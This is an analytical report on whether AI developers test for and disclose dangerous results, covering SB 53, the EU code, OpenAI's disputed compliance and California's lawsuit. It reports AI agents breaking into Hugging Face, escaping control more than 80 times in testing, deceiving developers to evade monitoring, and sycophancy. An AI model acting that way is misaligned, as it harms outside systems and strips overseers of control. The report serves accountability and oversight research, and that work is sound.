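Leading AI companies often publish bad results about their own models, whereas firms in the basic model publish good results and hide bad ones. OpenAI reported that its August 2025 model scored poorly on emotional reliance, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic than its predecessor. These examples show that something other than immediate sales affects what companies publish. How common concealment is remains unknown, because outsiders can't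 count the bad results that companies kept private.

Concern for its reputation is one possible reason a company may prefer not to know. Grossman assumed that the seller and buyer have no long-term relationship, to give the seller the strongest motive to hide bad news. But AI developers release new models every few months, and their employees sometimes talk to reporters. A hidden result that came out later could harm a company more than publishing it would have.

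It isn't always clear which results are bad for business. A high score for finding software flaws may alarm a safety researcher but attract a customer who wants to secure a network. Z.ai and Anthropic used the same hacking benchmark for these two purposes. The theory that a company may prefer not to know fits sycophancy and emotional reliance better, since a bad score on these does little to advertise a product.

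More importantly, buyers may not react to safety test results. Few people are likely to compare system cards before choosing a chatbot, and in OpenAI's trial before the April 2025 update, users preferred the version that flattered them. Buyers may also have little reason to react to results about biological weapons, because most of the victims would not be customers.

If profit doesn't depend on h, both of Polinsky and Shavell's formulas give zero, so a test has no commercial value whether or not the company must publish the result. A duty to publish would then discourage little testing, because customers would give the company no reason to test anyway. The company would need another reason to test, such as a law, an insurer or its own concern about the danger.

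Developers also use many of these tests to build their products, which lowers the net cost of testing. In the worked example, suppose the engineers of a low-cost firm would pay 0.025 for the same result. The test's net cost to the firm is then only 0.005, and the firm will run it even under mandatory disclosure. Tests of coding, hacking and research ability are useful to engineers. A trial of whether novices can produce a virus with a chatbot's help is much less useful to them, which may be one more reason such trials are rare.

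Companies usually know something about a risk before they test for it. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have different expectations about their own products, buyers should take a decision not to test as a bad sign. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the April 2025 update, so an outsider who knew this should have worried more about the missing test than about a missing test for a danger nobody there had thought of. But outsiders seldom know what staff suspected at the time.

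An AI company can't count on staying ignorant. Once a model is public, anyone with access can test it. Two people built a sycophancy benchmark within days of OpenAI's update, for example. Skipping a test may keep a company from learning about a problem before release, but not for long afterward if the problem is easy to see in ordinary use. The company can stay ignorant longer about dangers that take specialist knowledge to measure, or about models it never releases.

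### Requiring the test as well as the result

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, it would be right to make them publish everything they find, because no firm could avoid disclosure by staying ignorant. Casper and colleagues list 15 policies for producing better evidence about AI, and one is a version of this approach that would require developers to assess the risks of their most advanced systems and report on the assessment.

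It is hard to decide which tests to require. In the worked example, requiring every firm to test would cost an average of 0.115 per firm, for information worth at most 0.02. A regulator who doesn't know what a test costs each firm can't easily tell which tests are worth running. The case for compulsory tests is much stronger when a product could kill thousands of people, but the regulator still has to choose the tests and decide how thorough they must be.

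Polinsky and Shavell give examples of how narrow testing rules can be. US rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but didn't require tests with a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. A rule that required AI companies to give their models a virology quiz could have the same weakness, since a company could comply without learning whether its model helps anyone in a laboratory.

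Some companies may also ignore a duty to test. Dahm and colleagues cite evidence that drug companies sometimes fail to run the further trials that are often required after a medicine is approved. They suggest monitoring both whether a company tested and whether it hid the result. A fine for not testing should make ignorance less attractive, but they left the full effects of such a policy for later research.

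A less demanding rule would require a company to list the risks it has named but not tested for. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms that haven't tested would like to prove that they aren't hiding results, but a private auditor can't confirm it. The government has a better chance, because it can demand documents and question people under oath. Dahm and colleagues describe earlier work in which a voluntary database that let companies prove they had no results was enough to restart the unravelling.

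Such a statement would tell readers what is missing, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to more tests. In the worked example, untested firms would no longer be under suspicion, and the value of a test would fall from 0.058 back to 0.01. An AI company might be more embarrassed than those firms to call a danger severe and then admit that it hadn't tested for it, but the admission would do it little harm if customers didn't mind.

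## What pledges and laws require companies to test

Until 2025, AI companies published safety results mainly because they had promised governments that they would. The European Union and California have since introduced stricter rules. The EU has a list of risks that developers agree to assess. California lets each company write its own safety framework and can fine companies that don't follow theirs.

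| Text | What it asks about risks and tests | What the company publishes | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Report the safety evaluations it ran, including on dangerous capabilities | A report on each major release that goes beyond the state of the art | July 2023 | None, because the pledge is voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing risks | How it carries out safety evaluations, with exceptions for danger and trade secrets | May 2024 | None, because the pledge is voluntary |
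| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Assess four named risks and any others specific to the model | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these are needed to reduce risk | July 2025 | The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |
| California's SB 53 | Describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, then do what it described | Its framework, and a summary of assessments and results with each new model | In force since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |

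### Promises without a deadline

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies pledged to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Under the terms quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the reports should cover the safety evaluations Google had conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Google could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

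In Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to be open about how it carried out safety evaluations. It could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it would then share those details with its home government.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published the report. It didn't answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

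Google said it had tested the model but not reported the results, and nobody outside the company could confirm the testing at the time. Google later published a report on the model, one of the three that Reed and colleagues checked.

Critics called the missing report a broken promise. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still counted. That would be a weak defence, since a report published weeks after release can't help anyone decide whether to start using the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, said that lawmakers would need to create transparency rules that companies couldn't avoid.

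California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its summary by the time it releases a new model. If Google did the same thing today with a model that the law covers, it would risk a fine.

### New federal promises in 2026

The US government still relies on voluntary cooperation. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Three months later, the administration had not published the framework it uses for these reviews, so outsiders could not check which risks it covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it.

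On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". News reports also mention an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check a company's tests against its promises, but the company would face no legal penalty for ignoring the accord.

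### The EU's fixed list of risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to show them how to comply, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers don't have to sign the code, but if they rely on it, the EU's AI Office can use it to judge whether they comply with the Act.

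METR (2025) has drafted an example framework for companies. It covers the same four risks that OpenAI named in May 2026: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company using it must also look for other large-scale risks from its particular model. This requirement matters because, as Stelling and colleagues found, most companies had made almost no commitment to look for risks outside their existing categories.

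A fixed list makes it harder for a company to drop a risk on the grounds that it doesn't meet the company's own criteria. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework but later named manipulation in its governance framework. The EU list is probably why, since California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation. But OpenAI still prefers to monitor manipulation after release, so the list has so far had more effect on which risks the company names than on which it measures.

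That approach doesn't fit easily with the code. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes evaluations as an integral part of assessing risk throughout a model's life. Signatories also accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard is useful against weak tests, because a company that gave its model an easy biology quiz when better tests were available would have trouble meeting it.

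Signatories also have to get outside experts to evaluate their models independently. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip this evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The exemption for similar models saves work when a company makes a small update. But it depends partly on comparing benchmark scores, which are of little use once a test has become too easy. The comparison would also do little to catch a fault that none of the benchmarks measured, such as the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

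The other exemption could apply often because there are so few outside evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found a similar problem in OpenAI's own proposals for regulation, arguing that the proposed audits depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. If a law requires an audit before anyone can do one properly, the likely result is a long delay or a superficial check.

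The code gives the public less information than it gives regulators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when this is needed to reduce risks. They may not have to publish even those summaries for a model that is "similarly safe or safer". An outsider could therefore find no results for a risk that a company had tested thoroughly.

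### California's law on companies' own frameworks

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act's main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Smaller companies that train such models have to publish only basic information about them, such as the release date and intended uses.

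A large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law sets the same bar as OpenAI's governance framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, but also counts serious injuries towards the 50. The incident has to involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
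- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition covers less than the EU list. It leaves out manipulation and counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal closely supervised the model throughout would apparently fall outside that part of the definition.

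SB 53 doesn't require any particular test, but a company must run any test it promises in its framework. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds, how it assesses whether a model has crossed them, how it uses third parties and when it updates the framework. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessments under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card.

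So the law requires a company both to test and to publish, but only for the assessments in its own framework. For anything else, a company can still avoid unfavorable results by not testing, the problem Polinsky and Shavell described.

The rules on secrecy are more helpful to readers, because someone who sees a marked redaction at least knows that the company withheld something. A company can redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years.

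SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company has to describe its use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit, so the company could presumably write that it uses assessors very little.

The law gives some protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An employee could use these protections to reveal a biological test that a manager had suppressed. They would help much less for someone who knew that a test for emotional reliance was missing, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk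 doesn't include that risk and the employee might not have a covered job. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees.

Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fines. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that has the full set of duties. Fines for several violations could add up, but bad publicity may worry a large company more.

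The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that SB 53 mirrors New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature had already approved. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Why a company might promise less

Suppose one company's framework promises tests for eight risks before every release, while a competitor's promises tests only for the three kinds of conduct in California's definition. If both companies test for the same six risks, including those three, the first has broken its framework and the state could fine it, but the second has tested for more than it promised.

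A company's framework has to cover catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so a company that ignored weapons altogether would probably be in violation. But it can choose a high threshold, a cheap test, or wording too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, slightly overstated this freedom when he told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

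Companies can also weaken a framework later. If the change is material, SB 53 requires them to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require the justification to be a good one. Stelling and colleagues noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment when companies don't publish and explain their changes. The law addresses part of that problem.

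In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy, for example, no longer includes the company's earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacks adequate safeguards. The company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones overtake it and the world may be no safer. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, so a pledge with this exception would probably lapse when people are most worried about companies cutting corners. Axios reports the criticism of the other three companies but not their reasons.

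SB 53 could add to the pressure to weaken pledges, since a promise to pause becomes a legal risk once it is in a company's official framework. But there is no good evidence that this is why any of the four companies changed their policies. A company with a weaker pledge may also still pause, as OpenAI did with its work on Astra in August.

If a company relaxes its pledge to pause at a threshold, it also faces milder consequences for failing a test for that threshold. It may then be more willing to test properly, though the result has less influence on what it does.

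### Models that stay inside the company

The White House commitments of 2023 covered major public releases, so the reporting pledge did not apply to a model that only staff used. The EU code applies throughout a model's life. SB 53 also covers internal use, but it keeps most of the information from the public.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company reviews its assessments before using a model extensively internally. The framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must send summaries of any assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

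SB 53 requires the public summary only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model with an outside evaluator mainly for testing doesn't count. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for a year, assess it carefully and comply with the law without publishing a report on it.

OpenAI has interpreted these duties narrowly. Its governance framework applies to models it has released and, "in some cases", to the risk that models it uses internally will circumvent oversight. OpenAI doesn't explain which cases.

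The law's rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only cases where somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but this doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

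OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but did not physically injure anyone. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, considered this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047.

OpenAI also called for a stronger law in August 2026, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). The company had previously opposed SB 53, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

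### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

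OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card.

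On OpenAI's own reading, whether it complied depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, one of the company's Research Categories. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model did not have it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, because an earlier and less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

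Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't find the framework ambiguous. OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it. If the company had revised the framework beforehand, outsiders could have judged the new rule on its merits.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. California doesn't appear to have announced any ruling or fine over the complaint since then.

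### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project made a further accusation against OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's governance framework, which it adopted in May as its official framework under SB 53, sorts models into risk tiers. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not assign any tiers, which the Midas Project counted as at least three violations.

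OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as the foundation of its approach.

For cyberattacks, this may be mostly a difference in labels. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the older framework, and its description of that level closely matches the top tier in the newer one, so readers can work out roughly where Astra belongs. OpenAI hasn't defined any tiers for manipulation, so it has none to report.

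The accusation is most serious for loss of control. The governance framework defines tiers for this risk, and a model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. The Preparedness Framework includes tests for AI self-improvement, which is part of this risk, and the Astra card describes tests of the model's alignment. Neither document gives an overall conclusion about loss of control.

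If OpenAI assigned a tier and kept it private, it may have failed to publish a result that SB 53 requires it to summarise. If it didn't assign one, it may have failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI has some grounds to dispute this, because the framework commits it to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and most of the loss-of-control tiers are labelled exploratory.

Having two frameworks also makes OpenAI's promises harder to enforce. The company says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If a future model breaks a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that it hasn't violated its legal framework. A critic could answer that the governance framework describes the two documents as working together. No court seems to have decided the question.

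### Investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. At the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI about other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that attorneys general from 15 states were also seeking information from OpenAI, and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies.

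California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, failing to follow its own internal policies, and testing models in an environment they could escape from, even though it knew the models were dangerous.

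The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If they are accurate, OpenAI has publicly described only a small fraction of the incidents it knows about.

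OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed its users, including by encouraging paranoia and self-harm. SB 53 was written for AI catastrophes and largely doesn't cover those harms, so general consumer law may matter more for them.

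California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. It is also asking the court to make the company install monitoring systems and use secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 lets each company describe its own precautions for internal use. If the state wins, a judge could set some of those precautions for OpenAI.

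## How outsiders can check what was tested

California's attorney general can demand OpenAI's internal records. Researchers, journalists and customers usually start with only what a company publishes, though some can also test the model and a few get access to the company's internal information.

The table below lists the main ways of checking, roughly in order of the access they need. It refers to the five states a risk can be in: not named, named but not tested, tested but not reported, tested weakly, and tested and reported.

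| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing public documents | Whether the company named the risk and reported a test, and sometimes whether the test was weak | Whether an unreported test exists | The reader | The reader |
| Asking the company | Whether a blank means "not tested" or "not reported", if the answer is true | Anything the company won't discuss | The reader, plus some staff time | The company chooses what to answer |
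| Rerunning tests on the public model | Whether a reported test was weak | What the company did, and what the model can do without safeguards | The tester | The tester, within the company's terms of use |
| Evaluation by a government institute | Whether the company's tests were weak, sometimes before release | Often, which tests the company ran itself | Taxpayers | The institute and the company, by agreement |
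| Review by an invited group | Whether the methods were weak, and sometimes whether unreported tests exist | Anything outside the agreed scope | The group's funders or the company | Depends on the contract |
| Audit of internal records | Whether a blank means "not tested" or "not reported" | Unrecorded work, and risks nobody thought of | The company or the state | Depends on the contract or the law |
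| Disclosure by an employee | The same, for tests the employee knows about | Other teams' work | The employee, who risks their job | The employee, a journalist or a regulator |
| Evaluators placed inside the company | Potentially all five states | Depends on their access | Not settled | Depends on the terms |

### A check that needs only public documents

Anyone can carry out this check:

1. Save the safety framework that applied when the model came out, and note its date.
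2. Copy out each promise to run a test. Note the risk, the model version, the test conditions and the timing, and whether the company also promised to publish the result.
3. Look for the matching result in the system card and any addendum to it.
4. Compare the version and conditions of the test with the promise and with the released model.
5. Ask the company about each blank.

Outsiders should ask developers questions narrow enough to answer with yes or no. "Did you run this test on this model?" is harder to avoid than "How do you approach biological risk?"

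The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey of nine AI companies included six questions about outside testing before release, three about internal deployment and sixteen about whistleblowing. Four of the companies didn't answer.

### OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. A company can fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which helps show what information the model already contains. It can also fine-tune the model on laboratory procedures, which shows how good at biology a determined group could make it.

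OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to test models given this specialist training. It would run its evaluations on ordinary versions with carefully written prompts and on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. It would repeat the evaluations as often as needed, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. The promise covered all four risk categories of the time: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy.

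OpenAI also planned monthly reports to its leadership and board, but it didn't promise in the framework to publish every result. If a result is missing from a later system card, OpenAI may have broken its promise to test or kept it without publishing the result. The original wording is easy to check because OpenAI still hosts the framework and the AGORA database has a copy.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of only its older, less capable models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI wrote in its o3-mini report that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to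 *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

Steven Adler, who led dangerous capability testing at OpenAI according to his Lawfare biography, reached a similar view from public documents. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to such testing, but wrote that its published reports didn't make clear whether it was following through. If it wasn't, he said in a comment quoted by Outsource Accelerator, "the public deserves to know."

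The system card for o3 and o4-mini had the same omission. In a July 2025 comparison of companies' testing methods, the Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI had tested a version without the usual safety training but did not report fine-tuning it for a particular field or task. But OpenAI published that card on 16 April 2025, one day after replacing its 2023 framework, so the old promise had formally lapsed, although OpenAI must have done most of the work on o3 while it still applied. The earlier o1 and o3-mini are clearer cases because OpenAI released both under the 2023 promise.

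Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for processes like fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. In The Decoder's account, these statements don't answer whether anyone had tested a fine-tuned o1 or o3-mini. If OpenAI does document its methods openly, the absence of such a test from its reports suggests, but doesn't prove, that it ran none.

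The Financial Times reported that OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through a model's development, rather than the final models. A former technical employee called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. An outsider would need both versions to check that claim.

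OpenAI tested for biological risk and published the results, so that risk was not a coverage gap. But the test conditions were wrong by the company's own 2023 standard.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it has done since

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that testers should tailor their methods to the access an attacker would have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can train the model further. OpenAI can still run fine-tuning tests on models whose weights it won't release, but it no longer promises to.

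Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025), though he welcomed the updated framework overall.

The narrower rule has a reasonable basis. Customers who can only send messages to a model can't retrain it, so a test of a retrained version may exaggerate what they could do. But thieves could retrain a stolen model, and better prompts or software might later draw out abilities that fine-tuning would have revealed earlier. In a discussion under his post, Adler added that companies sometimes have specialised versions of their own and don't seem to test those either. Another participant, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. Colleagues had assured him that it eventually would.

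OpenAI says its framework can apply again after certain changes, including letting customers fine-tune an existing model. Someone checking the company's tests should therefore look for a new assessment whenever it opens a model to fine-tuning or releases weights.

OpenAI ran specialist tests on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it released in 2025. It trained the model for biology and cybersecurity to see whether an attacker could push it to the High threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and reports that OpenAI had already tried it on o4-mini, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, and showed METR records of those tests. The o4-mini system card did not mention them.

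OpenAI may have done that work after publishing the o4-mini card, so it doesn't prove that the company withheld a finished result. But a reader who concluded from the card alone that nobody had ever tested a fine-tuned o4-mini would have been wrong.

### The STREAM checklist

STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist to help readers judge whether a company's reported test was any good. McCaslin and others developed it in 2025 with advice from people in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks.

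| Part of the checklist | What a reader should be able to find |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test concerns, which results would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to bring out its abilities |
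| Performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or another useful comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast for the near future, the time allowed for studying results before release, and any disagreements |

The checklist has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives. A test graded by software, for instance, doesn't have to meet the criteria for human graders. That leaves 23 for any one test.

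When Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two people usually scored each test separately and then settled differences with the third author. They gave partial credit if a report contained the minimum information and full credit if it also contained most of the rest. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

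Taken together, the three reports at least partly met 16 criteria but fully met only eight. The documentation for any single test met far fewer than 16. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

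The companies often left out different things, so each could have improved its report by including what the others did. For example, on a virology benchmark that all three used, Google DeepMind gave the uncertainty in its score but no human comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

Anthropic's report also included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for simple recall or for planning. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the dangerous parts of one question, such as the name of the pathogen, and publishing the rest, as OpenAI had done in earlier research. If a company can't safely publish how it brought out a model's abilities, it could show the details to an independent group, which would publicly confirm that the work followed good practice.

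STREAM helps readers tell a weak test from a sound one. It can't reveal a test that a company never mentioned, and it doesn't cover human uplift trials or red-teaming. The three authors had also helped to write the standard they applied. They acknowledged that others might score the same reports differently, and thought that reporting had generally become more detailed.

OpenAI has since endorsed several of the same ideas. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of advanced models increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers can now check OpenAI's system cards against that list.

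### When a score doesn't explain the conclusion

A report can be detailed and still not explain why the model is safe. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for this. He argued that their models often scored high on tests for dangerous abilities, and that the companies usually didn't explain why such scores showed that a model lacked those abilities.

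OpenAI judged its o3 model to be close to the High threshold for biology but still below it. Yet METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of the four biology evaluations. Stein-Perlman could find no explanation of how OpenAI reached its conclusion from those results, or of what result would have changed it.

He had similar complaints about the other two. Anthropic repeatedly said that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet help people consistently through the hardest stages of making a weapon, citing six multiple-choice tests and mentioning red-teaming. He was less worried about the company's cybersecurity results, which were low enough to fit its conclusion, though it didn't say what score would have been too high.

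Stein-Perlman also thought companies were underestimating their models' abilities because of poor elicitation. On part of a benchmark for AI research, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already got 0.51 from its predecessor. Google DeepMind's score on a similar test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman picked these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

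The companies can reply that no single score can establish whether a model is dangerous, and that experts have to weigh all the evidence. Reed and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for this approach. But outsiders will struggle to check an overall judgement if the company never says which evidence mattered most.

METR had the same problem, despite having much better access than Stein-Perlman. During its review of gpt-oss-120b, it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" covering results, threats, safeguards and more. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't reveal the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had recorded them.

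OpenAI may well have had an answer to Stein-Perlman's question that it chose not to publish. METR suggested a compromise in which a company regularly updates its thresholds and shows them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. Reed and colleagues proposed publishing a set of results that would indicate higher risk, without requiring the company to apply them mechanically.

### Running the tests again

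People with access to a model can test it themselves instead of relying on the developer's scores. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, so SplxAI, a red-teaming company, ran its own tests. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI found the new model ignored its safeguards and allowed deliberate misuse three times as often as the previous model. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding problems, but others could repeat the comparison because both models were publicly available.

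Rerunning a test can also expose a weak one, as SecureBio did with the harder version of its virology benchmark, but it can't show what the company did internally. SplxAI's result, for example, didn't show whether OpenAI had skipped the same test or had run it without disclosing it.

Outside testers normally get the finished product with its safeguards on, so they can rarely measure what the model could do without those safeguards. They also have to pay for their own computing.

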